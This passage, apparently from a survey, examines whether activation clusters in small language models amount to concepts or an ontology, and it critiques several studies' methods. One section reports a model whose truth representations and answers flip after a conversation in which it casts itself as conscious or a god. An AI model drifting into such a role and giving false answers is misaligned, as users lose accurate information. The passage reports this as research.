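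There is also a theoretical reason to expect broad groups before narrow ones. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) began with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted each column's average. Singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, breaks the result into components, each with a singular value σ that measures its importance.

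Under simplified assumptions, including a squared-error loss, the model learns component k rather suddenly, at a time proportional to 1/σₖ. A distinction with a singular value of 2 would take twice as long to learn as one with a value of 4. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", with an animal or plant as the next word. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, came between epochs 40 and 200. Broad categories also apply to more of the examples, so this result doesn't show whether the model learned them first because they are general or just because they are frequent.

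### Single components and combinations

Zhao and Thrampoulidis found individual components mostly hard to interpret in simplified versions of TinyStories and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts of two to six words. One side of a component, positive or negative, may contain verbs, names and prepositions together. But combining the signs of the five to seven most important components, as in the tree of verbs described earlier, gave groups that a person could name. The examples from TinyStories were past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names, and those from WikiText-2 included months, numbers and units.

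K-means gave similar results. Grouping the TinyStories words into 32 clusters in the top five dimensions again produced a cluster of past-tense verbs and one of proper names, so the recognisable groups don't depend on dividing the space by signs. An analyst who inspects one direction at a time could miss a category that several directions define together.

These groups came from the table of words and contexts, not from a trained model. According to a theoretical result, a model's word and context vectors take their geometry from this table after long training if the model's width is at least the size of its vocabulary. GPT-2 small doesn't meet that condition because its vocabulary is far larger than its width.

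Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore also tried the method on the rows of a trained GPT-2's output matrix, one for each token in its vocabulary, and found groups that they describe as richer in meaning. Their evidence is a set of word clouds, which do not show what share of the groups make sense. Some of the groups are recognisable, but because they come from the output matrix, they do not show how an inner layer represents a word in context.

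### Do groups become tighter in larger models?

Last-layer activations can be grouped by the next token, without running a clustering algorithm. All activations that precede "dog" form one class, and all those that precede "cat" form another. In image classifiers trained for long enough, each class's activations often shrink almost to a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for this effect in 230 models trained on TinyStories, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, widths of 64 to 1,024 and 1 to 12 layers.

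Complete collapse is impossible for language. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of these continue with a comma. The activation after "time" is identical in every case, so it has to belong to several classes at once. The question is how close the models get. For two classes a and b, Wu and Papyan measured

V = (σₐ² + σ_b²) / (2‖μₐ − μ_b‖⁴)

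where μ is a class's mean and σ² is the average squared distance of its members from that mean. V is small if the members of each class are close together and the two means are far apart. The average of V fell sharply as models grew, more with width than with depth, and it also fell with longer training.

Part of this fall may only reflect larger vectors. If every activation doubles in length, the numerator of V is multiplied by 4 and the denominator by 16, so V drops to a quarter although the arrangement is the same. Wu and Papyan found that the class means did move further from their common centre in wider and longer-trained models. That could also be a sign of tighter classes, so we can't tell from V alone how much of the fall comes from larger vectors.

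Another of their measures avoids the problem because stretching all the vectors equally does not affect it. It is how often the nearest class mean corresponds to the same next token as the model's top prediction. This agreement also generally increased with size and training, so the final activations of larger TinyStories models do group more neatly by next token.

Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one model, changing only the order of the data. Agreement between the two predictions was linked to lower loss on new text (R² = 0.49, p = 0.0001). The link was weaker for V (R² = 0.19, p = 0.0485), and because they ran seven such tests, that result could easily be chance. The result for agreement is much stronger, but it covers only one small architecture after a single epoch.

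A class of activations that precede "dog" is very different from a concept of dogs. It includes every context in which "dog" came next, whatever the context was about, while activations that precede "puppy" form a separate class. Clustering the last layer of a larger model may simply give cleaner groups by upcoming word.

Gordon and colleagues tested the effect of size differently, by checking whether pairs that clustered together in Pythia-14M were still close together when they recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In every model, the clusters' conductance stayed well below the value for random groups, which is about 1. This is good evidence that the larger models respond to many of the same patterns. However, pairs with the same next token would probably stay close for that reason alone, so a stricter test would compare the clusters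 with random groups in which every pair has the same next token.

When Gordon and colleagues clustered the larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. This does not necessarily mean that larger models distinguish fewer patterns, since sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier with more heads, and a model that responds to more patterns at once may have less clearly separated groups. The research group's interactive plots show separation getting worse for some patterns and better for others as models grow. Multiplication signs in mathematical text are more spread out in models above 70M, but only the 160M model, not the 70M one, seems to separate the double spaces between multiple-choice answers.

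### Tokens within a single text

Another approach is to cluster the tokens of a single text instead of a large sample. In a 2026 forum study, researchers ran HDBSCAN separately on each layer of all four GPT-2 models. The texts included a passage from the *Iliad*, Python code and a page of French fiction. About half of the tokens belonged to a cluster, and the trained models had around 50 clusters per text, regardless of model size.

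The researchers repeated this on GPT-2 large with random weights of the same overall magnitude. The share of tokens in clusters was in a similar range, so it is not evidence of anything learned. However, the random model's clusters were fewer, larger and closer together than the trained model's. By layer 5, most pairs of tokens in the random model had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

The researchers concluded that the transformer architecture pulls tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this. They started from a mathematical result that tokens in a highly simplified transformer first form temporary clusters and eventually merge into one point. The experiment fits this account, but the researchers scaled the activations to length 1 without subtracting their mean. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly, which adds a similar vector at every position,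 so cosines can approach 1 even if the differences between tokens remain. Those differences would explain how SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights could still produce features that were easy to interpret.

The number of clusters is also less meaningful than it seems. The minimum cluster size was two, so any close pair could count. In a text of 450 tokens, 50 clusters that cover half the tokens average four or five tokens each, and some may be repetitions of one word. The researchers left interpreting the clusters to later work.

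In later layers of the trained model, unclustered tokens received almost 90 per cent of the attention although they made up only about half the text. This finding deserves caution because the first token probably explains much of it. The first token attracts a great deal of attention in GPT-2, and it stays unclustered because no other token in the same text has a similarly extreme activation.

### Surface form or topic?

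A second forum study separated what a text is about from how it is written. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared GPT-2 small with the much larger Gemma 2 9B. The author wrote 688 short texts in seven categories, such as mathematics, Python and formal English. Most ideas appeared in three forms. For example, one subtraction appeared as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

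The author first looked for specialist features, which are SAE features active on many texts of one category and form but few texts from other categories. The comparison left out other forms of the same category, so a feature for subtraction in any notation could have counted as a specialist for all three forms, but this rarely happened. The average Jaccard similarity between the top five specialists for two forms was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma. Two lists of five have a similarity of 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.25 if they share two, so the typical overlap was between one and two features. About a third of the pairs of forms shared none.

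Comparing the full lists of SAE strengths gave a different result. In GPT-2, texts from the same category but in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, against 0.14 for texts from different categories. For Gemma, one part of the report gives these figures as 0.83 and 0.70 and another as 0.93 and 0.80, but the gap is about 0.13 in both. In both models, shuffling the category labels almost never produced a gap as large as the real one.

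Between 7 and 38 per cent of Gemma's features were active on a text, compared with about 1 per cent of GPT-2's. This raises the cosine between any two texts, so Gemma's smaller gap doesn't show that topic affects its features less. The silhouette score was higher for topic than for form by 0.08 in Gemma and 0.04 in GPT-2. The models differed in their SAEs as well as their size, so the experiment doesn't show that size alone caused any of these differences.

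The author goes further than the evidence in describing the grouping by category as grouping by meaning. Texts about Python share words and symbols, conversational texts share a tone, and the two verbal versions of a subtraction share most of their vocabulary. Comparing the results with those for shuffled labels rules out chance, but it doesn't rule out shared vocabulary as the explanation. A more useful comparison would be a classifier that sees only the words, or the same SAE on an untrained model's activations.

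The author also switched off specialist features to see whether the models' output changed. The effect was greatest for foreign languages. Switching off the features changed up to 58 per cent of GPT-2's answers to German prompts at layer 10 and 91 per cent of Gemma's answers to Spanish prompts at layer 37. For formal English, almost nothing changed in either model. Some specialist features therefore affect the output, but the result for one category doesn't carry over to another.

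### Differences between layers

The study tested layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 and layers 23, 30, 37 and 41 of Gemma. Topic groups appeared in all four GPT-2 layers but only in the last Gemma layer. The author concluded that GPT-2 develops topic groups earlier, but these tests can't show what happens in the first half of either model.

In GPT-2 small, groups for compass directions and weekdays appear as early as layer 0, and the rings of weekdays, months and years show that such groups can also appear in layer 7. In trained Pythia models, features in later layers tend to respond to a wider range of tokens, which would allow groups that depend less on a particular word. In the last layer, groups based on the next token become more prominent, as in the TinyStories models.

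This suggests that the middle layers are the best place to look for clusters that go beyond single words. But the evidence comes from different models and methods, and a cluster that seems to disappear between two layers may only have become harder for one algorithm to separate.

### What the clusters are about

The clearest groups are based on word form, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers and runs of spaces. Separating them requires little knowledge of language. Representing whether a token is inside a word helps a model predict the rest of that word, so the distinction is useful even to the 3-million-parameter model.

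Grammar is almost as well represented. Pythia-14M's cluster of prepositions has 7,071 members, far more than most of the other clusters that Gordon and colleagues illustrate. Past-tense verbs and modal verbs also form clusters. Many clusters concern the conventions of particular kinds of document that are common in the Pile, such as mathematical texts or web pages. A model trained only on children's stories would have no examples from which to learn these conventions.

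Topic groups are easy to find in whole texts and in the part of an activation that reflects the document it came from. Shared vocabulary can produce neat groups, so they are weaker evidence of abstract concepts than they appear.

Some clusters contain words with related meanings. Pythia-14M has one for months and seasons and another for "people" and other plural nouns that refer to groups, each with a few hundred members. It also has one for words such as "thus" and "therefore". But a model could learn these clusters from grammar and common phrases, because months appear in a narrow range of phrases, such as "In March 2014" and "On September 15", and "thus" and "therefore" occupy similar places in an argument.

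None of these studies establishes an ontology. The closest thing to a set of relations in Pythia-14M is a network of clusters for web pages. Several clusters cover the opening bracket of a tag, others cover tag names such as "div" and "span", and others cover closing tags. Clusters are linked because one prediction depends on an earlier token, as a closing tag depends on the tag it closes, and not because one cluster is a kind of another.

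## From a coherent cluster to a stable concept

Suppose a cluster of weekday names in GPT-2 small has passed every test so far. It is coherent, an untrained copy of the model has nothing like it, it returns with new seeds and new text, and moving an activation towards it changes the predictions. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-2 small has a concept of weekdays, but this takes several further premises:

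- The label is right. The members belong together because they are weekdays, and not because they all tend to follow "on".
- Later layers respond to that property, and not to something that merely accompanies it.
- The model can make mistakes about it, for instance by treating a person called Friday as a day.
- The cluster plays the same part with new words, in new combinations, and in other tasks and contexts.

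### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and fitted them to language models. They apply to a pattern of activations, such as the residual-stream vectors at one layer while the model performs a task. The pattern represents a property if it meets all three:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
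- Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

The information criterion is easy to meet. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and they would do so even if nobody looked at them. Interventions of the kind described earlier test the use criterion. The misrepresentation criterion is less familiar. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who explains the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" to be a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a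 word as the wrong part of speech.

Errors also help to settle what a cluster represents. In "Crusoe handed the spear to Friday", the last word names a person. If its activation falls in the weekday cluster, the model may have misclassified a person as a day, or the cluster may represent the seven weekday names whatever they refer to, in which case there is no error. We can explain away any wrong member by widening the label in this way.

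Harding's solution is to look at the task. An activation is wrong if it causes later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks, which usually makes the output worse. When "Friday" refers to Crusoe's companion, a researcher could check whether the model predicts the next token worse if the activation at "Friday" falls in the weekday cluster, and whether moving the activation out of the cluster improves the prediction. If neither happens, "weekday" is probably the wrong label.

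*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that takes two pairs of items and outputs whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. One part of the network carries the information that the items in a pair are the same, and the output depends on that information. When that part treats two different items as the same and the network gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the items.

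*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but not the third, and argues that a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task. Errors are still useful evidence when two labels fit the same cluster, even if the definition doesn't require them. The objection about tasks is more serious here, because a person's concept of a weekday isn't tied to one task.

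### What a concept adds

A thermostat arguably meets all three criteria. Its reading carries information about the temperature, the thermostat uses the reading to switch the heating on, and the reading can be wrong. Yet few people would say it has a concept of temperature. Philosophers and psychologists usually expect at least three more things of a concept.

A concept applies to new cases. Someone who learns that "Dorvek" is an extra day between Monday and Tuesday can immediately use the word as the name of a day. To test this in a language model, one could write "Dorvek is the day after Monday. We talked about Dorvek" and a second version that defines Dorvek as a town. Both versions end with the same sentence, so if the final activation falls in the weekday cluster only after the first definition, that sentence can't be the reason. Both versions must also contain the word "Monday", or its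 presence alone might explain the difference.

Concepts also combine. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1982 that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. One could test for this in a small model by pairing weekdays and months with "last" and "next". Moving an activation from "last October" towards the weekday cluster should make "morning" more probable without making future-tense verbs more probable. This would show that the two properties can vary independently, which is only the simplest kind of combination. A guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish, so the average of the "pet" and "fish" centroids could easily be far from the activation for "guppy".

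Finally, a concept should stay much the same from one task or context to the next. If a person sorts whales with mammals and lists mammalian features for them, but then rates them as most similar to sharks, we would wonder which concept of a whale that person has.

### The case that clusters can meet these demands

The best evidence on new cases comes from larger models, where Park and colleagues' category vectors and Sakata and colleagues' linear map often worked for words the researchers had held back. Combining concepts also looks possible in principle, because an activation is a sum and later layers can respond to its parts separately.

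A defender can add that a concept learned from word statistics can still be real, since people also learn much of what they know about Napoleon or electrons from words. The concept should be judged by what the model can do with it, so its origin in word statistics is a reason to run more tests on new cases and combinations.

Few such tests exist for small models, and not all of the results are encouraging. GPT-2 small has a ring of weekdays in calendar order, yet GPT-2 did hardly better than guessing when Engels and colleagues tested whether it could count forward from a given day. So although the ring is the arrangement that looks most like a concept of the week, it seems to give the model little of the ability that such a concept gives a person.

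### The case that they reflect word statistics or the researcher's categories

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared clusters with categories from classic psychology experiments. Their data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. They took vectors for these items from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, including GPT-2, and grouped the vectors with k-means. They measured agreement between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information (AMI), a version of mutual information in which chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

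All the models did better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the vectors in the embedding table and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size. In OLMo-7B, AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, so training produced the agreement.

But word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that can't process sentences, scored about as well as the best layers of the language models. Agreement with human categories is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond word co-occurrence. This fits Nava and Wyart's finding that co-occurrence alone can produce a hierarchy.

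The design also made the clustering much easier. Shani and colleagues set K to the number of human categories, and every item came from one of those categories. K-means therefore had to separate chairs from robins without the thousands of words that belong to neither category. Choosing the best layer afterwards raises the score further. This is a reasonable test of whether the vectors contain the human categories, but it can't show that the model would divide its vocabulary this way if nobody had supplied the list.

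The models also did not do well at ordering the members of a category by typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues correlated human typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category's name. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most GPT-style models, and it was even lower in the layers where the clusters agreed best with human categories. Similarity to the word "bird" is a rough measure of typicality, since the word has uses of its own, but the low correlations suggest that a cluster can have nearly the right members without the internal structure of the human category.

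*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* gives a more demanding form of the statistical objection, requiring that later operations respond to what a state is about and not merely to its position in a distributional space. It's hard to see how any experiment could establish this for a model that has only processed text, because everything it has learned about weekdays is also a fact about the distribution of words. A narrower version is testable. Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution, so it would fail the earlier test of word against sense. A cluster that passes contains information that word2vec lacks, even if that information is also statistical.

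### Constancy across tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether three tasks would reveal the same relations among 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. In the first task, participants listed features, and raters then checked these against every concept. In the second, participants chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last, they rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7. The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other answers from people in the United States.

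Suresh and colleagues turned the answers from each task into a three-dimensional map of the 30 concepts. They then calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances could be explained by another map. GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, did the same tasks.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and choices between words | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | below 50% |
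| Choices between words and ratings | 72% | below 50% |

GPT-3's results on its most consistent pair of tasks agreed only as closely as people's results on their least consistent pair, even though the human answers were given in two languages and collected years apart. FLAN-T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, did not reliably separate the tools from the reptiles in its ratings.

Random noise in GPT-3's answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A map fitted to 90 per cent of its choices predicted the rest with 78 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for people, so GPT-3 was at least as consistent as people on this task. The choice of concepts is a limitation, because much of the agreement may come from the distinction between tools and reptiles. The human maps separated those two groups sharply but showed little structure within either.

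GPT-3 might also have had the same internal groups in all three tasks but given different answers because it was bad at turning those groups into numbers from 1 to 7. One could check this by recording the activations for the 30 words under each task's instructions and clustering each task's activations separately. If the clusters agreed but the answers didn't, the problem would lie in later steps. Models like GPT-2 small can't reliably follow such instructions, so for them comparing activations is probably the only practical version of the experiment.

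### Constancy within a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations directly, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each followed by a right or wrong answer, and trained a classifier on the residual stream at the answer to find a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

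In a first test, the conversation began with an announcement that it was "opposite day" and a few false answers. For new questions, the direction then put false answers on the "factual" side and true answers on the other. Perhaps the classifier had learned only which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both situations.

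They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it ends up describing itself as a god. The new direction still worked for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed again. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy without a conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
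|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

When two chatbots in the script argued for and against their own consciousness, the activations swung back and forth with the role. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations reorganise to fit the role the model is playing, and caution against describing this as a change of belief.

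Despite this finding, the model may still have a concept of truth, just as an actor can know what is true while saying false things. But the direction evidently isn't a fixed marker of truth, because its meaning depends on the conversation. In a separate experiment, pushing activations along one direction sometimes had opposite effects on the answers at different points in a conversation. An intervention that works on isolated sentences may therefore fail, or have the opposite effect, after a few pages of text.

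The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion-parameter version. Models below 1.5 billion parameters may adapt less to a conversation or lack the concept, so this result doesn't show that their concepts are more stable. A fair test for a weekday cluster would use a sentence that GPT-2 small handles well and place it separately after a diary, a fantasy story and a passage in which "Friday" is a person's name. It would then check whether the cluster and the effect of the intervention stay the same when they should.

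### GPT-2 XL and "Algos"

Some claims about ontologies in GPT models are based on text the models generated. In *GPT-2 XL's capacity for coherence and ontology clustering*, MiguelDev (2023) fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to answer as a persona called "Aligned AI". Many answers were coherent, but some drifted into talk of a being called "Algos", a "Deus Ex Machina" and "Divine Consciousness". MiguelDev called these themes "clustered ontologies" and suggested that the model had reorganised its knowledge around them.

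MiguelDev did not measure any activations, so "clustered" here describes themes that a reader noticed. The themes are easy to explain, because MiguelDev notes that the phrase "AI Algorithm" runs through the fine-tuning data, and many of the prompts also supplied the themes. One asked whether Algo was "the Deus Ex Machina or the Machine God", and 7 of the 75 replies contained "Dear Algo AI". Later prompts began by calling Algos the god of the machines, and one asked why Algos had destroyed Deus Ex. The replies were also inconsistent about what Deus Ex was, with one describing a simulation of humans and another a groundbreaking piece of AI technology.

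The size of a model's file depends only on the number of parameters and the bytes used for each, so an unchanged size isn't evidence for MiguelDev's claim that fine-tuning had rearranged the model's patterns without losing any. MiguelDev pointed out that the file remained about the same size, at roughly 6.23 billion bytes. But GPT-2 XL has about 1.56 billion parameters, and at four bytes each they take up 6.2 billion bytes whatever the model has learned.

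The claim is also based on a single training run. To test whether the themes come from the method, researchers would need to fine-tune several copies with different seeds, and several more on data without the word "algorithm". Readers who didn't know which copy was which would then count the themes in replies to neutral prompts. MiguelDev released the model but withheld details of the method, so others can't repeat the training exactly.

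They could, however, run the same ordinary text through the released fine-tuned model and the original GPT-2 XL, cluster both sets of activations, and look for groups that only the fine-tuned model has. A group for "Algos" would have to include passages that express the theme without the name, and moving activations towards that group would have to make the model write about the theme after neutral prompts. To show an ontology, they would also have to find relations between such groups. Without these results, the evidence supports only the claim that one fine-tuned model often wrote about certain themes.

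### Definitions from GPT-J's embedding space

The forum post *Mapping the semantic void* worked more directly with the internals of a model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The author replaced a token's embedding with an arbitrary vector and asked GPT-J to complete "A typical definition of" that token. Vectors near the centroid of all the real embeddings produced "a person who is not a member of a group". Vectors further out produced definitions about royalty, religious orders, holes and small round objects, and those at very large distances produced mostly definitions about group membership again. The author tentatively described these layers as a bizarre, primitive ontology.

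A control weakens this reading. When the author put nothing between the quotation marks, the completion was "A person who is a member of a group." This is one of the most common definitions in the experiment, and GPT-J evidently produces it without a vector. It may be what the model writes when prompted for a definition but given nothing to define. The wording of the prompt also matters. With "According to the dictionary" and a vector very close to the centroid, about 90 per cent of the answers were "to be" or "to become". Further from the centroid, the different prompts gave similar themes, and the empty-string control doesn't explain the themes of holes and small round objects.

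Geometry explains some of the rest. According to the post, the real embeddings lie in two thin shells, one about 2 from the origin and the other about 1 from the centroid. Several readers replied that any single Gaussian cloud in so many dimensions would look like this. The distances fit this explanation, since the centroid is 1.718 from the origin and √(1² + 1.718²) is 1.99.

GPT-J's layers also rescale each vector before processing it, so they respond mainly to its direction. The directions of all vectors within 0.1 of the centroid agree to within about 3 degrees, so we would expect them to get the same definition.

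Even if the layers of definitions are real, they are mostly at distances from the centroid where GPT-J has no token embeddings. All but about 1,500 of its 50,257 tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, while definitions of small round objects appear mainly at distances from 2 to 200. If the embeddings for coins and kings are about equally far from the centroid, the model can hardly use that distance to tell them apart.

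A better test would use several empty and nonsense strings as controls, and include prompts that don't ask for a definition, such as a story in which someone picks up the unknown thing. It would also vary direction and distance separately. If the themes persisted under these conditions, the next step would be to record the residual stream in later layers and check whether the arbitrary vectors end up near real words with the same theme. Evidence for an ontology of real words would have to come from the activations for those words in ordinary text.

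### What each claim requires

This table lists claims from weakest to strongest, and each also needs the evidence for the claims above it. They apply to a single model, so extending them to other models of the same kind requires repeating the tests on independently trained copies.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| These activations form a group. | The group returns with new clustering seeds and new documents, and few activations lie between it and its neighbours. |
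| The members share a property. | Judges who don't know the label recognise the property in random members, including those far from the centroid. |
| Training produced the group. | An untrained copy of the model, analysed in the same way, has no comparable group. |
| The group carries information about the property, beyond particular words. | Membership changes when a word keeps its form but changes its sense, and different words with the same sense fall in the group. |
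| The model uses this information. | Changing the activation shifts the predictions that depend on the property, in the expected direction and more than control changes do. |
| The model represents the property. | Activations that fall in the wrong group lead to matching errors in the predictions, and moving them to the right group corrects the errors. |
| The model has a concept of the property. | The group takes in new words on the strength of a definition, its effect combines with those of other properties, and it serves several different tasks. |
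| The concept is stable. | The same group has the same effects after long, varied and misleading contexts. |
| The model's concepts form an ontology. | In branches left out of the analysis, children inherit their parents' properties and siblings exclude each other where they should, and changing the parent's representation changes predictions about the child. |
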